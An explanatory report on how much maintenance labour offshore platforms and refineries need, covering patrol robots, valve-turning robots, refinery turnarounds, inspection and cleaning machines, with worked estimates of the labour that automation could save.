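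Maintenance hours on the platform alone understate the labour it depends on, because the ship also needs a crew. Island Clipper has a marine crew of 17. If they work 12 hours a day, a two-week campaign takes about 2,900 person-hours, nearly six times the theoretical yearly maintenance of a type 3 platform. Aker BP intends to keep Olympic Notos working continuously around Yggdrasil. With a crew of the same size on board all year, that ship would use about 37 person-years of labour annually. Several platforms would share that labour, and Maslin reports that a gangway ship ideally needs two or three platforms to be economical.

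### Why a refinery can't easily copy Oseberg H

A wellhead platform can leave separation and compression to its host, but a refinery cannot omit its difficult equipment because it needs that equipment to make its products. Many of its process units also depend on one another for feedstock, steam or fuel.

Replacing ordinary steel with corrosion-resistant alloy throughout an existing refinery would mean rebuilding much of the plant during shutdowns. Swapping whole modules requires room for a crane to lift them out, and designers may not have left enough between tightly packed pipes. Even an offshore platform can be hard to convert. In 2023 Havtil refused permission to house Sleipner B's workers on a gangway ship, Etterlid reports, because the platform didn't count as a simple installation and Equinor still planned to use its living quarters in winter.

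Avoiding a visit also saves much less at a refinery than at sea, because a technician can walk to a pump in a few minutes and go home at night. As with the type 4 platforms near shore, when visits are cheap there is less reason to buy expensive equipment that rarely needs attention.

A refinery can still adopt parts of the method as equipment wears out. For some liquids, it can replace an ordinary pump with one that a magnet drives through a sealed wall, so there is no shaft seal to leak. This removes one common repair, but the pump's bearings still wear. Crews also have to shut down furnaces and heat exchangers to clean out the deposits that build up in them.

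## Patrol robots in gas plants and refineries

In onshore refineries and gas plants, field operators can walk round the equipment several times a day to look for leaks, listen to pumps and read gauges. Robots have begun to take over some of these rounds. In May 2026 ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, announced that a tracked robot from the Austrian company Taurob was making routine inspections at its Taweelah gas compression plant, looking for gas leaks and unusual hot spots. The deployment shows that a large operator trusts a robot near live gas equipment. ADNOC has not published how many rounds the robot has completed, how often it needed help or what faults it found, so it is not clear how much labour the robot saves.

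### One patrol

Staff first map the site and teach the robot where to stop. On patrol, a laser scanner sends out pulses of light and times their reflections:

distance = speed of light × return time ÷ 2

A laser pulse takes 67 billionths of a second to reach a pipe 10 metres away and return. Software compares thousands of distances measured this way with the stored map to find the robot's position. Scaffolding put up since the mapping may worsen the match or block the route.

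At each stop, the robot photographs a gauge. Software finds the needle and the two ends of the scale, then converts the needle's angle into a number:

reading = lowest value + (needle angle ÷ full-scale angle) × range

On a gauge that runs from 0 to 10 bar over 270 degrees, a needle 135 degrees from the start indicates 5 bar. An error of 3 degrees in measuring the needle's angle would change the reading by only 0.11 bar. *Utilization of Robots for Autonomous Inspection in Offshore Unmanned Facilities* (Hara, Sakurai and Tanigawa, 2025) reports that Yokogawa's gauge-reading software gave accurate readings from images taken in shade, at night and from up to 30 degrees to one side.

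A plausible but wrong gauge reading is more dangerous than a missing one. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes software that classifies each attempt to read a gauge as a success, a known type of failure or something unfamiliar, so the robot can respond to the problem instead of reporting a bad number.

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, which shows how hot a surface is. A steam pipe is always hot, so its reading is best compared with that pipe's normal temperature. A pump bearing that runs hotter than it did last week may be short of oil.

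Gas is harder to measure because a detector only responds to gas that reaches it. A legged robot searching for gas on Mount Etna found five of eight sources, according to *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (2026). Wind had blown the gas from two of the other three away from the robot. A gas plant is smaller and flatter than a volcano, but wind can still carry gas away from a robot there, so a clean reading doesn't prove that no pipe is leaking. Some robots also carry an acoustic camera, which can locate a leak by its sound.

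The robot sends its readings to the control room by radio. Software links each reading to the right piece of equipment and flags unusual values, and an operator decides whether to send someone. The robot then returns to its charger. Taurob says its Inspector model can run for up to two hours per mission and takes an hour and a half to charge, so one robot can patrol for at most about 14 hours a day.

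### Explosive atmosphere zones

Ordinary robots can't work in much of a gas plant because a spark, a hot surface or static electricity could ignite leaking gas. Engineers divide the plant into zones by how often they expect flammable gas. In Zone 0 it is present constantly or for long periods, in Zone 1 it is likely to appear occasionally during normal operation, and in Zone 2 it is unlikely to appear, and lasts only briefly if it does. Inspection robots for these areas usually have Zone 1 certification under either the European ATEX rules or the international IECEx scheme.

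MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy* (2026) describes how the Swiss company ANYbotics designed its four-legged robot, ANYmal X, to avoid igniting flammable gas. Sealed chambers full of nitrogen keep the gas away from its electronics. Flameproof enclosures surround the battery and the 12 motors that move its legs. Conductive feet carry static electricity into the ground, and the robot monitors its own temperature.

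A flameproof enclosure can let gas in because its walls are strong enough to contain an explosion and its joints are narrow enough to cool any escaping flame before it ignites the gas outside. The strong walls add weight, and a heavier robot needs more powerful motors and a larger battery, which in turn need larger enclosures. The motors also can't run too hot. Mitsubishi's EX ROVR, a tracked inspection robot, has a T3 rating, which limits its surfaces to 200°C. Hara and colleagues say that certification can also rule out high-powered lasers and some optical instruments, so a certified robot may have poorer sensors than an ordinary one.

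Public prices are hard to find, but ANYbotics spent four years engineering a model that it began delivering in October 2026. The market for such robots is small, so each one has to recover a large share of the development cost. In an earlier trial at a gas plant in Shetland, four Taurob robots saved about £275,000 in a year, according to JPT's *TotalEnergies' Most Complex Robot Pilot Underway Offshore Angola* (2023). At that rate, about £69,000 per robot, a robot would pay for itself in about three years if it cost £200,000, not counting its own repairs.

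### Stairs, doors, weather and radio

Taurob's robots can climb stairs of up to 45 degrees, and ANYmal X walks up them. Smaller obstacles can cause more trouble. During the EX ROVR trial, staff had to lay a wooden platform over an obstacle on a landing before the robot could pass. A robot without a gripper can't get through a closed door. The plant can motorise the door or leave it open, though fire rules may forbid leaving it open. Some areas also require an entry permit, so a robot can't always enter them when an alarm sounds.

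Rain and low sun made some of the EX ROVR's photographs worse. The robot is certified for temperatures from 0 to 40°C, so it would have to be kept indoors in colder or hotter weather. Hara and colleagues expect offshore robots to face −25 to 50°C.

Steel vessels and decks block radio signals. Without a connection, a robot may be able to finish a familiar route, but a person can't see through its cameras or steer it. TotalEnergies therefore installed a private 4G network when it sent two Taurob robots to Pazflor, a floating oil production vessel off Angola, in June 2023. The robots' route covered five decks and about 1,700 inspection points, and the company expected them to handle 96 per cent of inspection tasks normally done twice a year.

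Some faults appear only after weeks of use. *AutoInspect* (2024) describes a robot that patrolled a British research facility for 49 days, during which people had to intervene 25 times. Twelve interventions were minor. In nine others, staff had to tell the robot where it was or restart part of its software, and in the remaining four they had to restart all the software or reboot equipment on board. One fault appeared only when the robot's computer got so hot that it slowed down. Excluding the minor cases, the robot went an average of 78 hours between interventions. In a refinery, someone could walk over and restart it, but on an unmanned platform, a fault that had to be fixed in person could stop the patrols until the next visit.

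### Results from Zhenhai, Aker BP and the EX ROVR trial

In 2025 the Chinese oil company Sinopec put a robot in a 12,000-square-metre area of spherical liquefied gas tanks at its Zhenhai refinery. The robot can patrol the area 12 times a day, collect 15 types of data and detect leaks up to 50 metres away, according to Yicai Global's *China's Energy Industry Is Becoming Testing Ground for Embodied AI* (2026). These figures come from Sinopec and describe what the robot can do, not how often it actually completes a patrol.

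Aker BP, which is building the unmanned Munin platform, has tested robots on two other Norwegian platforms. On the crewed Edvard Grieg platform, staff in Stavanger steered a Taurob robot and scheduled autonomous rounds. The robot took photographs and measured temperature and gas, according to Aker Solutions' *Successful robotics pilot boosts remote capabilities in Yggdrasil development*. Aker Solutions, the engineering company that ran the pilot, also installed a drone on Edvard Grieg and flew it from Stavanger. Drones can photograph high pipework without scaffolding, but each flight has to be scheduled around helicopter traffic. Aker Solutions estimates that drones could cut inspection costs by up to 70 per cent, according to JPT's *Aker Solutions Drone Sails Past Milestone*.

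Fenris is a harder test because the platform will be unmanned and reachable only by gangway from a ship. Aker BP's *Robot inspections at Fenris* describes a pilot with a Taurob robot before production starts in the third quarter of 2027. The company is testing how weather affects the robot and how reliably it communicates. It plans to judge the pilot on criteria including reliability, safety and cost, but has published no results.

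The trial of the EX ROVR robot for offshore platforms took place on land, at a Yokogawa factory in Komagane, Japan. The robot climbed an outdoor staircase to the roof, where it photographed valves and gauges, recorded sound and heat from rotating machines, and measured gas. It passed because it collected the required data at every point. The trial is good evidence that the parts of the system work together, but little evidence of how the robot would withstand months of salt spray.

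The most detailed results come from an unmanned Shell platform 175 kilometres offshore, where a robot from the Dutch company ExRobotics began work in 2024. Mildon (2026), the company's chief executive, reports in *Inspection robots complete six months of offshore missions* that 80 per cent of the robot's missions over six months needed no intervention. People made minor adjustments remotely in the rest.

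| Site | Missions completed | Failures | Human help | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenhai | 12 a day possible; no total | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Edvard Grieg | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Fenris | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| EX ROVR, Komagane | No figure | None reported | Wooden platform over an obstacle | No figure |
| Shell platform | 1,997 points inspected | None that needed a visit | Remote adjustments in 20% of missions | No figure |

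The Shell robot had 20 points to inspect, so its total of 1,997 inspections equals about 100 full rounds in six months. Two full rounds a day would have made about 365. Perhaps many rounds covered only a few points, or the robot patrolled less often than planned. It travelled 9.33 kilometres in total, or about 50 metres a day. Even so, it ran throughout without anyone travelling to the platform to repair it, which matters more there than the distance it covered.

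None of the five deployments has a count of the real faults the robot found or missed. Without those numbers, it is hard to know whether a plant could safely cancel the human rounds.

### The ARGOS robot

ADNOC is also working with Equinor, Petrobras, TotalEnergies and Taurob on ARGOS, a project to develop a robot that can act on what it finds. The robot is supposed to turn valves and lift equipment, either autonomously or under remote control, in temperatures from −20 to 60°C. JPT's *ADNOC Touts Robotic Deployment With More to Come* (2026) reports that the partners expected to introduce it by the end of 2026.

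As of early December 2026, the partners did not appear to have announced the robot's arrival at a working plant, and Taurob's website still labelled it a prototype. The site lists a weight of 145 kilograms and a turning force (torque) of about 150 newton-metres, and says the robot can lift up to 75 kilograms close to its body or 30 with its arm outstretched. A Taurob (2023) brochure gives the same torque and maximum lift. These figures are specifications, and the partners do not seem to have published results from trials on real valves.

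Development has been slow. Taurob (2021) announced that Equinor had joined the project in 2019 and that the first tests would take place in 2021. A robot that arrives at the end of 2026 will have taken at least seven years, and its first months of work will probably be another trial.

### Turning a stuck valve

Strength may not be the main problem. The torque on a valve is:

torque = force × distance from the centre of the wheel

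The pipeline valve standard described in Mecmesin's *BS EN 13942* limits the force needed to break a valve loose to 360 newtons at the handwheel, about enough to lift 37 kilograms. On a wheel 40 centimetres across, that force produces a torque of 72 newton-metres (360 × 0.2), about half of what the ARGOS robot can deliver. A valve that has rusted in place for years may need far more.

The robot's grip could fail first. Taurob gives the gripping force as just over 100 newtons. If two fingers pinch the rim of that wheel with 100 newtons, and friction lets each finger resist half that force sideways, they slip when the force on the rim reaches 100 newtons. That is a torque of only 20 newton-metres. The robot would need a tool that hooks round the spokes, and Taurob says the robot can use custom tools.

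Large valves have gears that reduce the force needed to turn the handwheel but increase the number of turns. Emerson's *KTM Series OV Heavy Duty Manual Gear Operator* lists gear ratios from 42:1 to 1,680:1 for valves that open with a quarter turn. A person or robot therefore has to turn the handwheel between 10.5 and 420 times. At ten seconds a turn, 420 turns take 70 minutes. The ARGOS robot's gripper can rotate endlessly, so it wouldn't have to let go of the wheel after each turn.

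The gripper also has to line up with the valve's axis, or it will push the stem sideways as it turns. *Robotic Valve Turning* (2026) presents a way to correct the alignment by measuring the reaction torque on the robot. In tests on small needle valves, *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024) found that one way of gripping overloaded the robot's wrist, so the robot aborted the attempt. A second, stronger grip succeeded every time, but tightening a valve took up to four attempts and about five minutes.

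*Lessons from the Field* (2026) describes an industrial emergency in which a team used a remote-controlled robot for the dangerous job of opening a valve, and had to invent a method for that particular valve. The lever was about 1.5 metres above the floor. The robot could have reached it by raising itself on its flippers, but it might have tipped over, so a workshop at the site built an extension for its arm. The extension ended in a loop of stiff metal rope that could catch the lever even if the operator aimed badly. The team first practised on a similar valve in another building.

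When a valve won't move, somebody has to decide whether to apply more force. The valve may be rusted or already fully closed, and too much force can break the stem and release gas. A robot can stop at a torque limit, but reaching the limit doesn't show why the valve is stuck. Turning the wrong valve could be worse, since it might send pressure towards a pump that a mechanic has opened. A cautious manager would have an operator approve each valve before the robot turns it. That makes it clearer who is responsible, but the robot saves less labour because the operator has to spend time on each approval.

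Marc Dassler, who runs the robot software company Energy Robotics, thinks trust has to come before robots press buttons or move levers. "Technically it's possible," he told Laursen in *Patrolling Robots Take Their Next Steps Offshore*. That seems right for an easy lever in a known position, but less so for a rusted handwheel behind a pipe. Plants can already fit motors to valves they use often, so the valves left for a robot are mostly ones that people rarely turn, which are more likely to be stuck.

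### Inspection hours and repair hours

Operators rarely publish separate figures for inspection and repair hours, so any comparison needs assumptions. In a hypothetical plant with 100 pumps, looking at each one for a minute three times a day would take 1,825 hours a year. If half the pumps needed a repair each year, and each repair took 40 person-hours including isolating the pump, repairs would take 2,000 hours. A robot that did every inspection would remove nearly half of the combined labour, but none of the repair work.

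The real saving could be much smaller. Field operators also take samples and turn valves on their rounds, so they may have to walk the route anyway. If people used to inspect an area three times a day and a robot now does it 12 times, nine of the robot's patrols replace no human work. Inspections inside a vessel still have to wait for a shutdown.

More frequent inspection can increase or reduce repair work:

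change in repair hours = extra faults × hours to fix each − breakdowns avoided × hours per breakdown

If a robot finds 20 extra faults a year that each take 20 hours to repair, it adds 400 hours of work. Preventing five breakdowns that each take 100 hours to repair would save 500 hours, but preventing only two would leave the plant with 200 hours more repair work than before. The first year is likely to be the worst, because the robot finds faults that have built up over several years. Some of these faults, such as a tiny drip, might never have caused a breakdown.

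False alarms also add work. Twelve patrols a day with at least 15 readings each produce at least 180 readings a day. If one in 100 falsely indicates a fault, staff have to check about 650 false alarms a year, which takes about 330 hours at half an hour each.

A robot can also save trips by checking alarms from other equipment. Laursen reports that more than 70 per cent of alarms from offshore wind turbines are false, and a robot on an offshore substation could let staff check some alarms without sending a boat.

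## A refinery shutdown and the thousands of workers it needs

Patrol robots can inspect a running refinery only from the outside. The owner has to stop the columns, reactors and furnaces for a turnaround to see inside them. Most major units need a turnaround every four to six years, according to Argus Media's *US refiners spread out heavy maintenance plans* (2020). By then deposits have clogged heat exchangers, catalysts have become less effective and corrosion has thinned some of the steel.

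Irving Oil's refinery in Saint John, New Brunswick, is Canada's largest. In autumn 2026 it was due for one of the biggest turnarounds in its history, and the company planned to bring in about 2,100 extra skilled workers from more than 55 contracting companies and 19 trades. The main job was to overhaul a cracking unit, which uses a catalyst to turn heavy oil into petrol and diesel. Oil & Gas Journal's *Irving Oil details plans for 2026 turnaround of Canada's largest refinery* (2026) reports that this would be the unit's first major overhaul since it started up in 2000.

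Irving Oil planned the shutdown to run from 8 September to 18 November, according to *Join Operation Osprey at our Saint John refinery*. Under the plan, contractors could open equipment from 11 September to 8 November, leaving three days beforehand for shutting down and ten afterwards for restarting. The company does not appear to have published final figures.

Other recent turnarounds were similar. Federated Co-operatives Limited's *2026 Turnaround* (2026) describes one at its refinery in Regina, and Sarnia News Today's *$100M Imperial Sarnia fall maintenance project begins* (2026) covers another in Ontario. The 2025 turnaround at Petronor's refinery in Múskiz, Spain, stopped 14 units so that crews could open, clean, inspect and recondition more than 393 pieces of equipment, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Petronor's Múskiz refinery begins major turnaround event* (2025).

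| Refinery | Planned length | Extra workers | Person-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint John, 2026 | 75 days | About 2,100 | About 880,000 | C$235 million |
| Regina, 2026 | Up to 54 days | 1,600 | 816,000 | Over C$150 million |
| Sarnia, 2026 | About a month | Nearly 1,000 a day | No figure | Over C$100 million |
| Múskiz, 2025 | About two months | No figure | No figure | €89 million |

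### More than 400 person-years in two months

If all 1,600 of the trades workers at Regina worked ten hours on each of the 54 days, the total would be:

1,600 × 54 × 10 = 864,000 person-hours

That is about 430 person-years, and it is an upper bound for those workers because the company expected the job to take "up to" 54 days, some trades arrive late or leave early, and people take days off. On Irving's pattern of six ten-hour shifts followed by a rest day, the total falls to about 740,000 hours. Federated Co-operatives' own estimate is higher, at 816,000 hours, probably because it includes some of the refinery's permanent staff, longer shifts or work done before the shutdown.

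Irving says its total is equivalent to more than 440 year-long jobs. At 2,000 hours each, that comes to 880,000 hours, about 25 times what a refinery would save in a year by cutting a control room from eight posts to four.

Turnarounds vary so much in the labour they need that total labour is a poor measure of automation. Irving Oil (2015) expected that year's turnaround at Saint John to need the equivalent of 800 jobs, nearly twice as many as in 2026, although the 2015 work cost less. The two projects covered different equipment, and the 2026 project may have spent more of its budget on parts.

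### Shutting down and fitting the blinds

According to Plant Services' *Behind the gate*, engineers begin planning a shutdown 12 to 18 months ahead by listing the jobs that crews can't do while the plant runs.

The shutdown itself takes three or four days, according to *Understanding California Refineries* (Ariza, 2026), an opinion article by a former control-room supervisor. Control-room operators reduce the flow and temperature in steps, and the automatic controllers hold each new target. Field operators open drains, connect hoses and push out the remaining oil and gas with steam, nitrogen or water. They then check that no pressure or hazardous material is left.

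A closed valve can leak, which would endanger anyone working inside a vessel. PTQ's *Q2 2026 Issue* (2026) notes that plans to repair small equipment while a plant runs can fail when the isolation valves don't seal. Crews therefore also block the pipe with a solid steel plate called a blind. It fits between two flanges, the bolted rims where sections of pipe meet. The crew loosens the bolts, spreads the flanges, slides in the blind with fresh gaskets and tightens the bolts again. Some pipes have a permanent plate shaped like a figure of eight, with one solid end and one open end, which the crew swings round.

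Powered wrenches turn the bolts, and hoists take the weight of large blinds. The rest of fitting a blind is manual work, and the fitters have to carry the tools up to each flange.

### Permits and the wrong flange

Before each job, an operator issues a permit that states what the crew may do, on which equipment and with what precautions. For work inside a vessel, a gas tester checks the air at every opening for oxygen and for toxic or flammable gas, and does so again before the next shift. Portable detectors can monitor the air continuously and sound an alarm automatically, but people choose where to put them and decide whether a job may start.

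An accident at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, in October 2024 shows what can go wrong. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, two identical units stood side by side. Operators had emptied and isolated one for maintenance, while the other was running and contained hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill almost instantly at high concentrations. A night crew of three boilermakers fitted 15 blinds in the empty unit. After the maintenance, four boilermakers who had never worked there took over removing them.

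An operator walked the new crew of boilermakers round the unit. By about 3 p.m. they had removed 13 blinds, each of which took roughly two person-hours. The operators had hung the tag for one of the last two, Blind 407, on a railing above it because they couldn't easily reach the pipe. The boilermakers didn't see the tag. They mistook a locking device on an identical flange about 1.5 metres away for the blind's marker, but that flange was part of the running unit.

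About 12 tonnes of hydrogen sulphide escaped, killing one of the boilermakers and another contractor working about 75 metres downwind. The permit had required an operator to be present when the crew opened that pipe, but the operator who issued it had gone home at the end of the shift and no other operator was there.

Loosening the bolts was the easy part of this job. A robot relying on the crew's sketch could have made the same mistake, because the sketch showed Blind 407 on a pipe that was not connected to anything. Electronic labels could help both robots and people if workers put each one on the right flange.

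A robot for fitting blinds would do more for safety than for labour costs. If a turnaround used 1,000 blinds, and each took two person-hours to fit and two to remove, the total would be 4,000 person-hours, or about 0.5 per cent of the hours at Regina.

### Scaffolding, insulation and bolts

Scaffolders build platforms around columns and between pipes so that the other trades can reach their work. Cranes and hoists lift the tubes and boards, but people assemble them, and each scaffold has to fit around the existing equipment. Rope-access workers, drones and crawling robots can make some scaffolding unnecessary for inspection, but repairs may still require it.

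Other workers cut off the metal jacket and insulation around a pipe so that inspectors can examine the steel. On older plants the insulation may contain asbestos, which requires a special crew. Pulsed eddy current testing can avoid some of this stripping. A probe outside the insulation sends a magnetic pulse that sets up electric currents in the steel, and the time they take to die away indicates the wall's thickness. A Chevron presentation in TWI's *Robotic Inspection Increasing Benefits To The Energy Industry* (2024) lists the method among the tools for insulated vessels and pipes. A technician still places the probe, and the test can easily miss small pits because each reading averages over an area.

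For the large bolts on reactors and heat exchangers, fitters use hydraulic tensioners. A tensioner grips the end of the bolt and stretches it with oil pressure:

stretching force = oil pressure × piston area

The piston in a bolt tensioner with an area of 20 square centimetres pulls with 200 kilonewtons at 1,000 bar, about the weight of 20 tonnes. To close a joint, a fitter stretches the bolt, spins the nut down and releases the pressure. The bolt then pulls back toward its original length and clamps the joint. To open the joint, the fitter stretches the bolt again and backs the nut off. One pump can drive several tensioners at once, so the joint tightens evenly.

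The tensioner supplies the force, but fitters have to carry it to the joint, screw it onto the bolt, connect the hoses and move it to the next bolt. If a nut has seized, they split it or cut it off.

### Pulling bundles and emptying reactors

Many heat exchangers contain a bundle of hundreds of metal tubes inside a steel shell. One liquid flows through the tubes and another flows around them. To clean the bundle properly, the crew pulls it out with an extractor, a hydraulic machine that hangs from a crane and clamps onto the shell. Fitters first remove the end covers. Riggers then attach the extractor, a crane driver lifts it, and an operator uses it to draw the bundle onto the machine's cradle.

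Catalyst removal is more dangerous. Some spent catalyst can catch fire in air, so contractors fill the reactor with nitrogen, in which a person without an air supply would suffocate. Much of the catalyst may run out through an opening at the bottom, and a vacuum hose can suck out more. The rest sometimes sets into lumps. Traditionally, a worker in a sealed helmet with piped air climbs in to break them up. Contractors can instead lower in a machine with a cutting tool and a suction hose, and an operator steers it remotely by camera. A crew still has to open the reactor, rig the machine over the opening, connect the vacuum equipment and deal with the waste.

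These jobs involve a lot of labour that has little to do with the machine's main task. InterPlan Systems' *Turnaround Project Planning Primer* tells planners to allow for moving cranes, setting up catalyst equipment, transporting bundles to the cleaning area, putting up barriers to contain dust and hauling away debris.

### Water jets and tank-cleaning robots

Crews clean most bundles with jets of water. If friction is ignored, the speed of a jet is:

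speed = √(2 × pressure ÷ density)

At 1,000 bar, water leaves the nozzle at almost 450 metres per second, faster than sound in air, and can cut through a boot. A remote lancing machine keeps the operator away from the jet. It pushes several hoses with spinning nozzles into the tubes at once, while the operator controls it from behind a barrier. The most automated models can also find the next row of tubes. The cleaning crew mounts and aligns the frame, replaces worn nozzles and works out what to do with a tube that is completely blocked.

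Suppose a bundle has 1,000 tubes and one hose takes a minute to clean each. Cleaning them all takes nearly 17 hours. A machine with three hoses would cut that to less than six, but if moving the bundle and setting up the machine take four hours either way, the whole job shrinks from about 21 hours to about 10, which makes it about twice as fast rather than three times.

Storage tanks suit robots better because they are large and contain few obstacles. Duffy (2022), writing for the Northern Irish company Re-Gen Robotics, describes a tank-cleaning job at a British refinery. The robot carried cameras and gas sensors, and its operator sat outside in a control unit certified for a Zone 1 explosive atmosphere. The system takes two hours to set up, which Duffy says is a fraction of the time people need to prepare to enter a tank.

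OGV Energy's *Asset Integrity* (2022) reports the company's claim that the robot can clean a tank in 2.5 days, when eight people would need eight days, and can cut the time people spend inside from 280 hours to zero. If the robot needed a crew of four, which is only a guess, the labour would fall from 64 person-days to 10. The company's example is a tank of light oil products such as petrol. Crude oil leaves heavier sludge, so the saving may be smaller for crude oil tanks.

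In a survey by Re-Gen Robotics, 86 per cent of respondents preferred to have their tanks cleaned without anyone going inside, but only a third of the companies had used some form of robotic cleaning.

### Inspection inside the vessels

Once a vessel is clean, inspectors look for cracks and measure the thickness of the wall. An ultrasonic probe sends a pulse of sound into the steel and times the echo from the far side:

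thickness = speed of sound in steel × echo time ÷ 2

Sound travels through steel at about 5,900 metres per second, so a wall 20 millimetres thick returns an echo after 6.8 millionths of a second. The inspector then estimates how long the wall will last:

remaining life = (measured thickness − minimum safe thickness) ÷ yearly loss

A wall that measures 12 millimetres thick and must never fall below 10 will last eight years if it loses a quarter of a millimetre a year. If it loses half a millimetre a year, it will last only four, which is too short if the next turnaround is five years away. A small measurement error can therefore determine whether a crew spends days on a repair.

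Robots can collect many of these measurements. A crawler with magnetic wheels climbs the inside of a steel vessel and films the surface or takes thickness readings along a planned path. Drones can fly up a tall vessel and film it, and some press an ultrasonic probe against the wall. Chevron lists all of these as available for turnarounds, along with scanners that map corrosion from outside while the vessel is still running, but the list includes no results. ADNOC tried drones and robots at its gas-processing sites and found that they saved time and operating costs, according to Journal of Petroleum Technology's *HSE & Sustainability*.

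No crawler suits every vessel. Magnetic crawlers can't hold on to plastic or most stainless steel. Silverwing's *How to safely inspect petrochemical pressure vessels internally* describes a polyethylene vessel that posed a problem for a magnetic crawler, which would also have had to cross slopes and joints without falling. Nexxis' *NDT of Pressure Reaction Vessels* reports that a contractor used a crawler that held on by suction to inspect stainless-steel reaction vessels two metres wide at a German chemical plant. Distillation columns are harder still for robots because trays divide them into dozens of shallow spaces, and somebody has to open a hatch in each tray before a robot can pass.

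A technician puts the robot into the vessel through an opening, manages its cable and steers it or watches its progress. An inspector then interprets the results. Nobody has to enter the vessel for the inspection, but if it finds a crack, a welder will usually have to go in to repair it.

### Welding, closing and restart

When a section of pipe is too thin, a crew cuts it out and welds in a new one. In orbital welding, a motor drives a small welding head around the pipe at a steady speed, and a computer adjusts the current as the head moves from the top to the underside. The welds can be very consistent. But a pipefitter first has to cut and shape the pipe ends, line them up and clamp them, and a welder has to fit the track, choose the settings and watch the weld.

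The welding head also needs clear space all round the pipe, which old refineries often lack. Orbital welding is most useful in a workshop, where contractors can weld many similar joints before the shutdown and deliver finished sections to the site. The last joint, between new pipe and old, is the most likely to be out of line, and a welder usually makes it by hand.

Technicians X-ray important welds, and some fail. *1998 Refinery Turnaround Final Report* (Dragan, 1998), a sample document with placeholder company names, treats a rework rate of about 15 per cent as normal. If that figure is realistic, more consistent welding could save time on repairs and repeat X-rays as well as on the welding itself.

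After the repairs, operators go into each vessel for a last look, and fitters close it with new gaskets. Crews commonly test repaired equipment by filling it with water and pumping the pressure above its normal level. The test relies mostly on the pump and gauge, while people walk round looking for leaks. The boilermakers then remove the blinds and hand the unit back to the operators. According to Ariza, the operators spend about four days driving out oxygen, checking pressures, loading catalyst and heating the equipment. The controllers take over individual loops as conditions settle.

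### What faster cleaning and inspection would save

The effect of a better machine on the whole turnaround depends on how much of the work it touches:

hours saved = total hours × task's share of hours × fraction of the task saved

Few published sources break down the turnaround workforce by trade. The closest is Government of Alberta and COAA's *Heavy Industrial Construction and Maintenance Workforce Outlook to 2020* (2017), which projected that boilermakers would make up 19 per cent of the workforce, scaffolders 14, heavy equipment operators 13, labourers 8 and electricians 6. These figures combine turnarounds with routine maintenance and new construction, so they probably overstate the share of equipment operators in a turnaround. The report gives no separate share for cleaners or inspectors.

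For a rough estimate, suppose cleaning takes the same 8 per cent of hours as the labourers and inspection takes 5 per cent, which is an assumption without a source. Suppose also that robots make a quarter of the scaffolding unnecessary. Applied to the 816,000 hours at Regina, this gives:

| Change | Share of hours | Fraction saved | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning takes half as long | 8% | 50% | 33,000 |
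| Inspection takes half as long | 5% | 50% | 20,000 |
| A quarter less scaffolding | 14% | 25% | 29,000 |
| All three | | | 82,000 |

The combined saving is 10 per cent, or about 41 person-years. The Alberta figures may not include specialist cleaning firms, so cleaning's true share could be higher. Even if it were twice as high, halving the cleaning work would save only 8 per cent. A drone that removes the need for a scaffold may save more labour on scaffolding than on the inspection itself, but the scaffolding saving disappears if the inspection finds damage that someone has to reach.

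About 90 per cent of the labour would remain. Much of this work is taking equipment apart, moving it, repairing it and putting it back together.

### Why the rest resists automation

A driverless mining truck repeats a few routes thousands of times, while a turnaround involves thousands of joints that look alike on a drawing but differ in practice. One has rusted bolts, another has a pipe that springs sideways when the crew loosens the joint, and a third has a gasket stuck to the metal. A fitter notices these differences by feel and changes method within seconds. A robot would need to recognise them and have the strength and tools to respond.

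Access makes this work harder for robots, because designers laid out the equipment for people who can lie on their side, reach behind a pipe and pass a wrench from one hand to the other. A machine that needs half a metre of clearance on every side can't reach many of the bolts. Designers can leave room for robots on a new offshore platform, but robots in an existing refinery have to fit the current layout.

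Hidden damage also adds work. Digital Refining's *Benchmarking and optimising maintenance for turnarounds* draws on a database of more than 1,350 turnarounds, mostly large and complex ones. On average, the work grew by 19 per cent between the date managers fixed the job list and the turnaround itself. In the best quarter of turnarounds, it grew by 7 per cent. Some of the growth came from late requests, and some from faults that crews found after opening the equipment. Growth of 19 per cent at Regina would add about 155,000 hours, nearly twice the combined saving estimated above.

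Inspection robots might help most here. If a scanner finds a thin wall while the plant is still running, engineers can order the replacement and have it ready. The repair takes as many hours as before, but nobody has to wait for a part. Two in five turnarounds in the database ran more than 30 per cent over their budget or schedule, which suggests there is plenty of room for improvement.

The tasks also depend on one another, so one delay can leave several crews idle. An inspector may be waiting for cleaners, who are waiting for a crane that is lifting a valve for another crew. Crews working close together also put each other at risk, for example when one is welding above another. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries sets aside eight hours of refinery workers' training for the hazards of each trade and how the trades affect one another. A robot that worked more slowly than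 a person, or needed an empty area around it for safety, could delay everyone nearby even if it did its own task well.

Planning software may be easier to improve than the hand work. AI could reschedule thousands of activities when a crane breaks down, or check that two permits don't conflict. This would reduce the time crews spend waiting, which counts as labour because contractors pay for it. But the same fitters would still have to do the work.

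### A machine that works once in five years

A robot that only fits one refinery's equipment spends most of its life in storage. Its cost for each turnaround is:

cost per use = (price + upkeep) ÷ number of uses

Suppose a robot for one type of reactor costs $500,000, needs no upkeep and lasts ten years. A refinery that needs it once every five years would use it twice, at $250,000 per use, but a contractor who takes it to ten refineries a year could use it 100 times, which lowers the cost to $5,000 per use. This is why the machines in common use, such as lancing machines, tensioners and tank robots, do tasks that many sites share, and why contractors often supply them.

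Sharing robots works less well when everyone needs them at the same time. Refiners prefer to shut down in spring or autumn, when demand for fuel is lower. BuildForce Canada's *Continued Growth In Heavy-industrial Maintenance Requirements Could Lead To New Market Pressures* (2024) projected that demand for turnaround workers in Alberta would peak at around 9,000 in May and 4,000 in October. A robot fleet large enough for May would be more than half idle in October, and its owners would pay for it all year.

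Workers cope with this pattern because they can take other jobs between shutdowns. A pipefitter can spend the summer on a construction site, while a robot built to remove catalyst can do only that. A general-purpose robot that could learn several trades would share the workers' advantage, but no such robot has yet worked through a turnaround as a fitter or boilermaker. Owners do pay for machines they seldom use in places where people can't safely go, such as high-radiation areas at nuclear sites.

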